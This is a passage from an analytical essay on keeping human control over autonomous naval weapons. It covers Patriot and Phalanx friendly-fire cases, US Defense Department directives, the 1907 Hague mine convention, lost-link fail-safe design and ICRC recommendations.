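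The later loss of a US Navy F/A-18 was more clearly a failure of supervision. After the Tornado accident, commanders had kept Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. In effect, a person now had to approve a launch rather than veto it. Hawley recounts that radar interference then made a false ballistic missile appear on Patriot's display. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the units below were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found the F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

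An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to terminate the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias, because the crews had done what their training and commanders had encouraged. Blaming a supervisor, like blaming an operator who approves an attack, is fair only if that person had a realistic chance to recognise the error and stop it. The director either did not know or did not remember what the order would do.

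Even very reliable identification may not prevent such accidents when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board estimated that the coalition's roughly 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. An error rate of one in a million would produce, on average, two mistaken identifications in two million observations. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. The Army later added checks and taught crews to question the system, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests.

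### The Phalanx accidents of 1991 and 1996

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett hit the battleship USS Missouri with about four rounds, but nobody was hurt. The Missouri had launched chaff, clouds of material that confuse radar-guided missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* states that the gun was in automatic engagement mode, "malfunctioned" and fired a quick burst at the chaff.

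"Malfunctioned" may be misleading, since chaff is designed to attract weapons that use radar. In the department's account, the accident happened during an attack by an Iraqi missile, which a British ship shot down. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it during a later alarm, after another British ship saw smoke from a burning oil well and warned of a likely missile. On either account, a supervisor had almost no chance to stop the burst once it began. Supervision failed earlier, when the crew left the gun in automatic mode with a friendly ship two or three miles away and chaff likely to drift between them.

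The accident on 4 June 1996 had a different cause. During an exercise west of Hawaii, the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri used its Phalanx to shoot down an American A-6 Intruder that was towing a practice target (Newdick, *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, 2021). Both aviators ejected, and the Yuugiri rescued them. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reports that a Japanese investigation blamed the gunnery officer for ordering fire before confirming the aircraft's position, and the captain for not catching the mistake. Requiring human approval would not have prevented the accident, because the gunnery officer had approved the attack and the captain's supervision failed.

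### Moving the supervisor ashore

A supervisor on a crewed warship can look at the ship's other displays, talk to the people running them and, if the software fails, physically shut the weapon down. A supervisor ashore who oversees an uncrewed vessel sees only the data sent over the communications link, and must use the same link to order the vessel to stop. A fault that makes the order necessary might also prevent the vessel from responding to it.

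The extra delay is usually a minor problem. Sending a photograph through a geostationary satellite and getting an order back takes less than two seconds, a small part of the 43 seconds in the missile example. The vessel's size matters much more. A small drone with a radar 4 m above the water would detect the same missile at about 15 km and, using the same interceptor, would have to launch within 25 seconds of detection. Classification would take 10 of those seconds and carrying out the order 5, leaving the supervisor about 10 seconds to decide, minus any delay in the link.

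Distance also changes what is at stake for the supervisor. The crew of a warship may die if they wrongly stop their own defences, while a remote supervisor defending an uncrewed vessel risks losing only equipment. This should make it easier to hold fire when in doubt, unless the vessel is protecting a crewed ship nearby.

### What silence means

A supervised craft continues an attack unless its supervisor tells it to stop. It may receive no order because the supervisor has checked the target and found nothing wrong, or because the supervisor is asleep, still thinking, busy with another craft or cut off by jamming. If the craft continues in all of these cases, an enemy can remove the human veto by breaking the link.

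The navy can instead program the craft to treat silence as refusal. This prevents unsupervised attacks, but the craft must then wait for approval before each attack, so the supervisor becomes an operator. The craft also loses the speed that was the reason for having a supervisor rather than an operator.

A compromise is to treat silence as consent only while the link is working. The craft would start no new attacks if it stopped receiving the regular heartbeat signal from the control station. But the heartbeat would show only that the equipment was working. To check that the supervisor was paying attention, the navy could require them to respond to prompts at regular intervals and to confirm that each new target had appeared on the screen. Requiring them to confirm every target would bring the system close to operator approval again, although they would be confirming only that they had seen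 the target.

A long time limit for a missing heartbeat allows some unsupervised attacks, while a short one interrupts the craft more often, sometimes in the middle of a real attack. Once the limit has passed, jamming stops the craft from starting attacks, much as it does under operator approval.

### The American exemption for uncrewed vessels

The Department of Defense's January 2023 directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. It exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms or occupied installations against urgent or overwhelming attacks. It also exempts operator-supervised systems that select and engage "materiel targets" to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels.

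Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, explains that the rule allows the system to attack materiel (military equipment such as aircraft, vehicles and missiles) but not people. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, notes that the Pentagon could now put a supervised weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. The older policy required people to be with the weapon, partly so that they could shut it down by hand. Scharre adds that the exemption for defending uncrewed craft, unlike the one for crewed platforms, is not limited to urgent or overwhelming attacks.

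This difference is curious because a navy has less to lose when the vessel under attack has no crew aboard. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" is "doing a ton of work". Almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory might count as defensive. Breaking Defense pointed out that enemy tanks tend to have people inside. So do attack boats.

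The exemption removes only the senior review. The weapon still needs testing and a legal review, its users must obey the law of war, and its design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not expressly permit attacks after contact is lost, although Breaking Defense concluded that a weapon could still fire if the network went down and nobody was on site. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators intervene and terminate engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the system fails. Its definition of failure includes jamming and degraded communications. On a strict reading, a remote weapon that keeps firing while its supervisor's link is jammed no longer fits the exempt category. On a looser reading, it still qualifies if its designers provided a way to intervene under normal conditions. The directive should state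 which reading applies, because an enemy is likely to try jamming early.

### Supervision in the three cases

In case A, the supervisor can examine the fast boat for a minute and still have more than a minute left to stop the attack. Supervision can work here, but firing by default is hard to defend. If the supervisor cannot tell whether the people aboard are fighters or fishermen, the drone will still fire unless the supervisor stops it. Requiring the supervisor's approval would be safer and, with this much time, would have little downside. Firing by default makes more sense if the drone detects an incoming missile.

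The American exemption might apply if the boat were attacking the drone itself. But the drone's job is to guard a strait, and firing at a boat on its way to attack another vessel might not count as defending the drone. The exemption for crewed platforms might apply instead, but only if the attack were urgent or overwhelming.

In case B, the jamming begins before the supervisor has answered. If the drone is set to treat silence as consent, it fires at a boat that nobody has finished assessing. The enemy would then gain little by jamming, but civilians in the strait would bear the risk of error. If the drone instead holds fire whenever the link fails, it stays under human control but may lose the fight. A navy might reasonably make a narrow exception for incoming missiles, which carry nobody and leave little time to respond. Even that exception would need strict limits, because the Patriot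 system mistook a crewed aircraft for a missile.

In case C, nobody is supervising the underwater vehicle. It could receive an order after surfacing, but that would be too late to stop the torpedo attack it is about to make. The American exemption would not cover the vehicle because it is hunting a warship, not defending itself. The directive also states that a general class of targets is not a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. The directive does not cover mines, so unless the Pentagon treated the vehicle as one, it would count as an autonomous weapon and need senior approval.

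## The weapon becomes harmless when control is lost

A supervisor cannot send orders to a craft whose link has failed, but the craft's designers can decide beforehand what it will do then. One account of human control allows a weapon to attack while people control it, but requires its designers to ensure that it becomes harmless when control is lost. Governments wrote a version of this rule for mines and torpedoes more than a century ago.

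### Two meanings of fail-safe

Amoroso and Tamburrini's fail-safe is a person who catches the machine's errors, while an engineer's is a device that makes the weapon harmless.

The person and the device guard against different failures. A person can notice an error that no designer foresaw, but needs time, attention and a working link to do so. A device works without these, but it reacts only to conditions its designers chose, such as a set period without contact. A device that reacts to lost contact would not have helped when the Patriot system mistook a British Tornado for a missile in 2003, because the crew were at the controls. In case B, jamming cuts the drone off from its operators, so only a device can help.

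A good fail-safe does not depend on the equipment that may have failed. If software must send a command to disarm the warhead, a crash in that software could leave the warhead live. A weapon that needs a continuous signal to stay armed is safer, because a dead battery, a crashed program or a broken wire disarms it. A moored mine can work this way mechanically, with tension in the cable holding a switch closed and a spring opening the switch if the cable breaks.

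A weapon can also be harmless to different degrees. A drone that has stopped selecting targets may still explode if a ship hits it. Even with its warhead disarmed, it is still an unlit hull carrying explosives in a shipping lane.

### The 1907 convention on mines and torpedoes

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 deals mainly with automatic contact mines. Its first article, in the text published by the US State Department, forbids navies:

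- to lay unanchored contact mines, unless these stop being dangerous "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to control them";
- to lay anchored contact mines that do not "become harmless as soon as they have broken loose from their moorings";
- to use torpedoes that do not "become harmless when they have missed their mark".

Under the treaty, a floating mine must become harmless within an hour of the crew losing control of it. UNIDIR misstates this in its 2015 study, which counts the hour from deployment. If a crew lays a mine, controls it for five hours and then sails away, the treaty allows the mine to stay live for up to one more hour, but under UNIDIR's summary it must be harmless after the first. The difference matters for uncrewed craft because counting from launch would forbid any armed patrol longer than an hour, while counting from the loss of control would allow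 a patrol of weeks if someone stayed in control throughout.

The treaty does not define control, and its rules for anchored mines are looser. Navies must take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. Once nobody is watching the mines, the navy must warn shipowners of the danger zone, but only when military needs permit. An anchored mine may therefore stay live with no one in control of it, which suggests the drafters worried most about live explosives that move.

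The convention legally covers very little of modern naval warfare. It applies only in wars where every belligerent is a party to it. The historical study *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, and that it effectively leaves out influence mines, which are triggered by a ship's sound, magnetism or pressure rather than by contact. The study nevertheless concludes that the convention has shaped customary law on sea mines.

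The treaty's one-hour limit also suits a drifting mine much better than a powered boat. In an hour, a mine in a one-knot current moves less than 2 km, while a boat at 25 knots covers 46 km and can attack several ships on the way. A rule for uncrewed craft could still set a time limit that starts when control ends, but it would need to prohibit new attacks much sooner.

### CAPTOR, a mine that worked alone

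The American Mark 60 CAPTOR, a moored torpedo that waited for a matching signature, was instead meant to work after the people who laid it had gone, and no person took part at the moment of attack. According to *Mk 60 CAPTOR mine*, a page from the VP-4 Association, a US Navy squadron association, an aircraft or submarine laid the weapon in deep water, and it could tell a submarine from a surface ship by sound.

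CAPTOR protected civilians by attacking only submerged vessels, few of which are civilian. This restriction worked whether or not anyone was in communication with the weapon, but it would not stop the weapon from attacking after a war had ended. The 1907 limits on contact mines did not strictly cover CAPTOR, because it could attack without a hull touching it. The rule on torpedoes that miss applies more closely to the torpedo it released.

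CAPTOR has left service, but the US Navy is developing a successor called Hammerhead. Janes, a defence publisher, describes it as a moored weapon that will detect and classify submarines over a larger area and attack them with a newer torpedo. Military Periscope, a defence database, reports that the Navy intends to lay it secretly from the Orca, an extra-large uncrewed underwater vehicle. If the Orca were out of contact at the time, nobody would have watched or controlled the mine after it left the vehicle. Any time limit that runs from the end of control would then have to start before the mine was in place.

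### What a craft can do when the link fails

Designers can choose among several responses to a lost link, and can combine them. Each depends on something that may also have failed.

| Response | Typical trigger | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | No heartbeat signal for a few seconds | An attack already under way continues, or the craft is destroyed because it does not shoot |
| Return to base or to a meeting point | Silence for minutes | Jamming or false signals also mislead its satellite navigation, or the enemy follows it home |
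| Wait in place | Silence for minutes, with a fair chance that contact will resume | It drifts, blocks traffic, runs out of fuel or falls into enemy hands |
| Disarm the warhead | Several missed contacts, a timer, or departure from the permitted area | The mechanism jams, or a false alarm ends the mission |
| Scuttle (sink itself) | Prolonged silence, low power or tampering | The hull stays afloat, or live explosives end up on a shallow seabed |

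Some craft destroy themselves with their own explosives instead of sinking. That keeps the technology from the enemy, but whether it protects anyone depends on where the craft is when it explodes.

The time limit for each response should reflect how easily people can undo it. Holding fire does little harm if contact returns ten seconds later, so a few seconds without contact can be enough to trigger it. A navy cannot undo a mistaken scuttling, so it should allow much more time before that response. A surface drone could hold fire after three seconds, head for a meeting point after five minutes, and disarm its warhead after several hours. With a single limit for every response, craft would either scuttle themselves during routine outages or remain free to attack for hours.

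Some weapons become more independent when the link fails. Lockheed Martin's *5 Fast Facts About the MK 48 Heavyweight Torpedo* (2025) explains that if the guidance wire of an American Mark 48 torpedo breaks, the torpedo switches to fully autonomous homing. This is ordinary guidance for a torpedo already closing on the ship its crew chose, but it might home on a different ship, which the crew could have prevented with an intact wire. A patrol craft that worked the same way would be far riskier, because it might have days left to find other targets, much longer than the rest of a torpedo's run.

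### The American rule on lost communications

In 2012 the Department of Defense adopted a rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Designers of such weapons aboard uncrewed platforms had to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapons would not select and engage targets that "have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator".

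Under the rule, a drone that lost its link did not have to return, disarm or sink, and it could still attack a ship its operator had already selected. Tan gives the example of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that circles before it strikes. It could pursue a selected target after losing its data link, which the rule would allow. Tan also cites Russia's V2U, which can reportedly find and attack targets that no operator has selected, without radio contact. The 2012 policy did not allow semi-autonomous weapons to do this. The rule did not cover fully autonomous weapons, but most of them needed approval from senior officials.

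The sentence on lost communications does not appear in the Department of Defense's 2023 version. Three other provisions now do most of its work:

- By definition, a semi-autonomous weapon is still intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, and the definition makes no exception for a failed link.
- A semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. A drone designed to start choosing targets when jammed has such a mode.
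- Any weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator.

For a truly semi-autonomous weapon, the practical result is much the same. But the 2012 text specified what the weapon must not do when communications fail, while the 2023 text classifies weapons by what their users intend them to do. A drone that picked a new target because of a software fault would plainly have broken the 2012 rule. Under the 2023 text, it would count as a failure, and designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The department adds that minimising them does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets", so it accepts some danger in return for a weapon that works. Both versions exempt mines, so neither would govern a weapon like Hammerhead if the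 department treats it as a mine.

Both versions let an operator select a group of targets, so the limits of that group matter when the link is lost. Tan describes a swarm of drones sent against a specific formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then attack the tanks one by one. A flotilla of attack boats would scatter just as easily. With a working link, the operator could select targets again, but a drone cut off from its operator would have to identify which boats had belonged to the flotilla. On a cautious reading, the selection lapses when the group breaks up, unless the drone has tracked each boat continuously.

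The wording may soon change again. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. No new version appears to have come out by early December. Restoring the 2012 sentence and extending it to supervised weapons on uncrewed vessels would settle what those weapons must do when an enemy jams the link.

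### How many missed contacts to allow

Suppose an underwater vehicle comes up once a day to contact its operators, on a patrol of 30 days. Each attempt succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and failures are independent of one another. If the vehicle disarms permanently after one missed contact, the chance that it will do so during the patrol even though nothing is seriously wrong is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

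The navy would lose the use of almost every vehicle this way. To reduce the risk to 5 per cent, each contact would have to succeed about 99.8 per cent of the time, which is hard to achieve with a small antenna in rough seas.

Requiring three misses in a row makes false shutdowns much rarer. Any three given contacts all fail with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. A run of three misses can begin on day 1, or on any of days 2 to 28 if the contact on the day before succeeded. Adding these up gives:

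0.001 + 27 × 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.025

| Missed contacts in a row before disarming | Chance of a false shutdown in 30 days | Longest time armed after a real loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 1 day |
| 2 | 23% | 2 days |
| 3 | 2.5% | 3 days |
| 4 | 0.24% | 4 days |

Under the three-miss rule, a vehicle that loses contact for good just after a successful call stays armed for three days. In that time it could drift 133 km in a one-knot current, or travel much further under its own power. With 20 such vehicles on patrol, there is also about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them disarms by mistake within the month.

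The weakest assumption is that contacts fail independently, because a storm or a jammer that blocks one contact may well block the next. Suppose that 10 per cent of contacts still fail overall, but after any failure the next attempt has a 50 per cent chance of failing too. The chance of three misses in a row within 30 days then rises from 2.5 to about 32 per cent. A navy that tested its vehicles only in good weather could badly underestimate how often they would disarm in use.

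More frequent contact attempts help. If a vehicle attempts contact every eight hours and allows three misses, it disarms within a day of a real loss of contact, and the chance of a false shutdown is about 7.6 per cent if failures are independent. But the vehicle has to come up three times as often, and it risks detection each time.

A better solution, where engineers can build it, is a reversible first response, in which the vehicle holds fire after one missed contact and may attack again after the next successful one. It would then be unable to attack for about three days out of 30 on average, and a real loss of control would leave it armed for at most one day. It could disarm permanently after a longer silence. However, an enemy may try to imitate any remote rearming order, so the vehicle needs a reliable way to check that the order is genuine.

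### An enemy could disarm the weapon by jamming

If a craft becomes harmless whenever it loses contact, an enemy can stop it with a jammer instead of sinking it. One jammer may protect many ships at once.

Designers can limit this vulnerability to jamming. If the craft only holds fire when it loses contact, the enemy must keep jamming for as long as its ships are within the craft's reach, and transmitting at high power reveals the jammer's position. A short burst of jamming is enough if the craft disarms permanently after a few seconds without contact, so permanent disarming should require a long loss of contact. A submerged vehicle that surfaces at times and places known only to its operators is harder to jam three times in a row than a surface drone guarding a fixed point.

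None of this helps when a drone must shoot within the next two minutes. The navy must then choose between a weapon that an enemy can disable by jamming and one that continues without human control. If it chooses the second, an enemy could jam a drone near civilian traffic and cause an attack that no one can stop, and the navy would be held responsible. A navy can reasonably accept the loss of some drones to avoid that. It should then assign tasks that must not fail to crewed ships, or to weapons whose targets a person has already approved.

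### Drifting explosives

A craft that has stopped attacking may still be dangerous to shipping, as several cases from the war in the Black Sea show. On 20 March 2026, an armed American-made surface drone washed up on a beach in northern Turkey. Yaylali (2026) reports in *US-made naval drone with active warhead washes up in northern Turkey* that navy specialists found it still operationally active and carrying a warhead, so any safety devices it carried had not made it harmless to the people who found it. The specialists towed it about 4 km out to sea and blew it up. It was the fifth uncontrolled surface drone found on Turkish shores since September 2025.

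Self-destruction can bring its own risks. On 5 June 2026, a Ukrainian drone exploded in the Romanian port of Constanta, near grain and liquid-cargo terminals. The Maritime Executive's *Mystery Surrounds Drone Explosion in Port of Constanta* (2026) reports that jamming had cut the drone's communications at sea, and that it apparently drifted about three nautical miles into the harbour, passing through a gap 60 feet (18 m) wide. The outlet attributes the blast to a self-destruct system, though what triggered it is not publicly known. *Ukraine claims drone ended up near Romanian coast after Russian jamming* (Butun, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian Navy blamed Russian electronic warfare and that Russia denied responsibility. If a timer triggered the explosion, the drone would have exploded wherever it had drifted.

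Nobody was hurt in Constanta because the authorities had evacuated the area. Ukraine had also told Romania that it had lost control of the boat. This warning resembles the one that the 1907 convention requires for anchored mines that nobody is watching, and it is probably the cheapest precaution a navy can take. It works only if the navy knows that it has lost the craft, knows roughly where, and is willing to admit the loss.

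People who find a silent craft cannot easily tell whether it is safe. In August 2026, a surface drone lay adrift near a Romanian drilling platform. A Romanian F-16 fired its cannon at the drone, and specialists then destroyed it. In Digi24's *Drona maritimă de lângă Neptun Deep*, the naval analyst H. I. Sutton judges that it was probably Russian and may have had no impact warhead, but notes a compartment that could have held missiles or flying drones. A disarmed craft should therefore show that it is disarmed, for instance with a light and a radio beacon. Its navy may object that these signals would also guide the enemy to it.

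Sinking the craft clears it from the surface, but a navy has to plan for this when it buys the hull. The drone in Turkey was made of high-density polyethylene, a plastic that floats, so flooding it would sink it only if the engine, warhead and other equipment were heavy enough. In shallow water, a sunken drone with a live warhead could later endanger divers and fishing crews. It is safest to disarm the craft before scuttling it, and to scuttle it in deep water if it can get there.

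### Harmlessness without judgement

A more basic objection is that even a perfect fail-safe prevents attacks only after people have lost control, and does not ensure that anyone exercised judgement beforehand. A drone that selected its own targets all day and disarmed when its link failed would still pass every test of the fail-safe. The weapon also disarms without anyone weighing civilian harm or deciding to show mercy. Disarming it stops justified attacks too, perhaps while the ship it was guarding is under fire.

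Defenders can reply that the device is only meant to prevent an attack when human judgement is absent. This is valuable when the judgement comes from elsewhere, either from an operator who approves each attack or from a supervisor with a real chance to stop one. On Roff and Moyes's account, a fail-safe could provide the timely intervention that meaningful control requires, but not the human order or the legal judgement.

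Making the weapon harmless when control is lost does more to prevent accidents than to establish accountability. Investigators can ask who set the time limit, who tested the mechanism and who sent the craft out knowing how often its link failed. These questions are clearer than asking why a program chose a target, but they concern only the harm that the mechanism should have prevented. An unlawful attack made while the link was working would need a separate explanation.

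### The fail-safe in cases A, B and C

In case A the link works, so the fail-safe does not activate and control depends on the operator. The fail-safe's settings still matter if the drone fires unless a supervisor stops it, because jamming that began just before the shot might not yet count as a lost link. The drone should therefore check for a current heartbeat signal immediately before firing, and hold fire without one. A brief satellite outage would then delay a shot by about a second.

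In case B, jamming starts before the operators have answered, and the drone must hold fire at once. The 1907 limit of one hour is too long, because the drone could fire at this boat and at any others that arrived within the hour. After holding fire, the drone should move towards its operators rather than wait in a strait full of ferries, where it may drift into traffic or be captured with its missiles. Moving may take it out of the jammed area and restore contact, but it needs a way to navigate if the enemy is also jamming satellite signals. If the loss of contact lasts for hours, the drone should lock its missiles so that they cannot be launched by a malfunction or by anyone who finds it.

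In case C, the outcome depends on what counts as losing control. If control means being able to reach the vehicle, the commander lost control when the vehicle dived, and the vehicle should have been harmless for almost five days. If the rule required daily contact and allowed three misses, the vehicle would have disarmed on the third day, and the warship would pass unharmed on the fifth. A navy that wants the vehicle to stay armed throughout a silent patrol has to argue that the commander's instructions are a form of control. That argument replaces the fail-safe account with one based on limits set before launch.

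An intermediate arrangement would keep the vehicle hidden. Every day, its navy could broadcast a short coded permission by very low frequency radio, which the vehicle can receive near the surface without transmitting. The vehicle would hold fire whenever a permission failed to arrive, so if the war ended, the operators could make it harmless within a day by stopping the broadcasts. This would fix the worst feature of case C, in which people ashore know of the peace but cannot tell the vehicle. But the broadcast would permit the patrol in general, and nobody ashore would know about this particular ship, so the vehicle could still torpedo it while its crew were trying to surrender.

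## Commanders set limits before launch

On one account, people control a weapon by deciding before launch what it may attack, where, for how long and under what conditions. If these limits are tight enough for the commander to have judged a particular attack in advance, nobody has to approve or stop it. On this account, the vehicle in case C could stay armed through ten days without contact. Article 36 reasoned similarly in 2013 about shells that pick their own target within a small area.

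### Judging every possible attack at once

A commander who sets limits before launch has to judge every attack those limits allow, whereas an operator judges a single attack on a ship under observation. Under the standard in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), any strike the weapon might carry out must be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time the weapon is active. The commander must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes after launch. The ICRC thinks this is possible only if tight constraints keep the number of possible outcomes small.

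The standard assumes that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon. Some lawyers dispute this, and one rival view is that the attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. In case C, that would be on the fifth day, with nobody present to make the legal judgement. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, favours activation because anything in the area that matches the target description is in danger from then on. The ICRC compares this with the 1996 rules on landmines, several of which apply once someone lays the mine.

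If the attack legally begins when the weapon is activated, a human still makes the legal judgement, but the attack in case C lasts five days. The duty to call off an unlawful attack would apply throughout that time, although nobody could fulfil it.

### Three kinds of control

Boulanin and colleagues describe three difficulties that limits have to overcome. The law requires value judgements, while the weapon works from sensor readings. The facts can change between programming, activation and attack. The commander also has to foresee the weapon's effects. This is hard even with simple software, because the effects depend on the surroundings, and harder if the weapon keeps learning after launch.

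Experts at a 2019 workshop in Stockholm disagreed about whether better technology could solve these problems or whether the law requires human judgement no matter how good the technology becomes. Both groups accepted three kinds of control, and the report recommends combining them.

| Kind of control | Examples | Availability in case C |
|---|---|---|
| On how the weapon works | Target type, area, duration, size of its effects, self-deactivation | The commander can set all of these before launch |
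| On the environment | Using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out | The navy can choose quiet waters and warn shipping, but cannot check that they stay quiet |
| Through human–machine interaction | Supervising the weapon and intervening | None while the vehicle is silent |

Case C therefore depends almost entirely on the first kind. Boulanin and colleagues argue that an attack is lawful only if the commander's assumptions about the target and its surroundings remain valid, and in case C nobody can check whether they do.

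Limits also depend on how well the commander understands the weapon. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* treats this understanding as the basis for choosing a weapon and controlling the context of its use. A commander who orders a vehicle to attack "only frigates" needs to know whether the vehicle recognises frigates by sound alone, and what else sounds like a frigate.

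### What the ICRC recommended in 2021

In May 2021 the ICRC urged states to write such limits into binding law. As the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) summarises them, the recommendations include bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those designed or used to apply force against people. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommended a combination of:

- limits on the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature;
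- limits on duration, area and scale, so that people can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack;
- limits on the situations of use, for example to places without civilians or civilian objects;
- requirements for effective supervision, timely intervention and deactivation.

A warship or a tank is military by nature, while a hotel becomes a military target only through its use, for instance when troops are staying there. The ICRC prefers targets that are military by nature because their status is less likely to change between activation and attack. They are also easier to recognise. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon triggered by the signature of an enemy type of submarine. A merchant ship is unlikely to set off such a weapon.

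This reasoning favours case C, where the vehicle hunts one class of warship. The proposed ban on weapons used directly against people would probably not cover the vehicle either, because its target is a ship, even though sinking it could kill hundreds. The ICRC discusses surrender mainly as a problem with weapons aimed at people, but a warship's crew can also surrender, so a ship's legal status can change even if it is military by nature.

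When the ICRC announced the recommendations, it said it understood them to match current military practice. According to its 2026 paper, a human currently supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time, many of the weapons are fixed in place, and most operate only where civilians are absent. A mobile, unsupervised torpedo carrier would depart from this practice.

The ICRC also holds that advance instructions alone are not sufficient precautions. It does not rule out every weapon that people cannot reach after launch, but such a weapon would need an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. Even then, a commander may have to use a weapon that allows human intervention if doing so is feasible. In case C, that might mean a crewed submarine, or the same vehicle programmed to surface and request instructions.

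### A bomb dropped through cloud

In *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Merel Ekelhof challenged an assumption behind much of the debate, that in ordinary warfare the person who releases the weapon controls it. She drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommended mix of weapons, an aim point and the weather forecast. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to within range, the computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses a switch. The bomb then steers itself to the coordinates by satellite navigation. The pilot probably never sees the compound,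 and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law.

It is debatable whether the pilot has meaningful control. Ekelhof thinks it more useful to ask whether the military organisation controls the critical decisions. In this case, control is shared by the people who set the objectives, approved the target, estimated the harm and chose the weapon. A rule that covers only the operator and the weapon would leave out most of the human judgement involved.

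This is a good argument against requiring the last person in the chain to make every judgement, but it is weaker for case C. Staff can share the work of approving a target only if they have a particular target to approve. The staff behind the F-16 knew which compound the pilot would bomb, where it was and roughly when the bomb would fall, while the staff behind the underwater vehicle know only the class of ship.

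### Writing a mission as a series of goals

Commanders can control a craft through its orders only if they know what those orders will make it do. The Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university, has worked on this problem for decades. Its *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* is based on the principle that a commander can trust a distant craft to do what it is told, and to avoid what is forbidden, if software has first checked that its orders are well formed and make sense.

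Brutzman and colleagues trace the method to two underwater vehicles. The first, Phoenix, went to sea in the mid-1990s with software meant to reason somewhat like a submarine commander. It worked, but the researchers concluded that nobody could, in general, prove that such software would carry out a given mission correctly. Its successor, Aries, used a simpler scheme with a finite number of states, so the researchers could check every possible outcome and prove that they had programmed its missions as intended.

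Phoenix and Aries carried no ethical constraints. When the researchers added them in the 2010s, they found that a goal needed a third possible result besides success and failure. Each goal in a mission now ends in one of three ways, and each result sends the craft to a different next step:

- *Success* means the craft has achieved the goal, so it moves on to the next phase.
- *Failure* means it has not, so it turns to troubleshooting or recovery.
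- *Exception* means that it has broken a constraint or is about to, so it holds or waits for instructions.

Commanders can set constraints such as safe zones, periods when permission applies, and time limits on delegated authority. Any step the craft may repeat also needs a condition that ends it, such as a deadline, low power or a maximum number of attempts. Without one, the craft could keep searching indefinitely.

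### A mission against pirates

In one of the project's four test missions, pirates in small boats are trying to seize a merchant ship far from the nearest warship. An armed uncrewed craft has to overtake them, warn them and, if necessary, attack. With the project's usual branching, a simplified version could run as follows:

| Phase | Success | Failure | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Launch | Start searching | Find the fault or recover the craft | Hold and ask for instructions |
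| 2. Search | Approach the boats | Search again until time or fuel runs low | Leave a prohibited area and report |
| 3. Approach and track | Warn the boats once a human confirms who they are | Go back to searching | Keep tracking without attacking |
| 4. Warn | The boats leave, so stay with the merchant ship | The boats continue, so ask a human for an order to attack | Hold fire and report |
| 5. Attack | Stay and protect the merchant ship | Report and await orders | Cease fire |

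The human commander controls the pace of escalation, must confirm the identification, and must order lethal force before the craft uses it. Brutzman and colleagues also include difficult conditions, such as low fuel and low ammunition, where the team must decide whether the craft should fight to the finish or stay in reserve.

Another mission shows why human confirmation matters. An enemy makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's electronic signals. In one version, a swarm of drones immediately attacks in response to the signals, which is a war crime. In the other, the drones compare the signals with other evidence and need a human to confirm the identification and permit lethal force. They don't receive permission, so they report the threat and search for whoever is responsible for the deception. An enemy could try the same trick on the vehicle in case C with a device that imitates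 a warship's engine noise.

Brutzman and colleagues allow people to authorise lethal force either in real time or in advance, so their scheme could in principle cover case C. But in both of their armed missions, a human authorises the attack during the mission. These missions are careful examples of operator approval backed by good written orders, and they give little support for replacing approval with orders.

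### What the checks and simulations showed

Before a mission begins, software checks that the orders contain no typing errors or impossible values. Further checks look for contradictions and missing steps, such as an attack with no target identification before it. The commander has to be able to read the orders and confirm that the team understands the mission and can carry it out. Planners can then run the mission in a simulator that models how the craft moves.

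The three-way branching keeps the number of possibilities manageable. The project's simplest mission, recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard, has eight phases. If the craft goes through each phase at most once, the number of different sequences of results is at most:

3⁸ = 6,561

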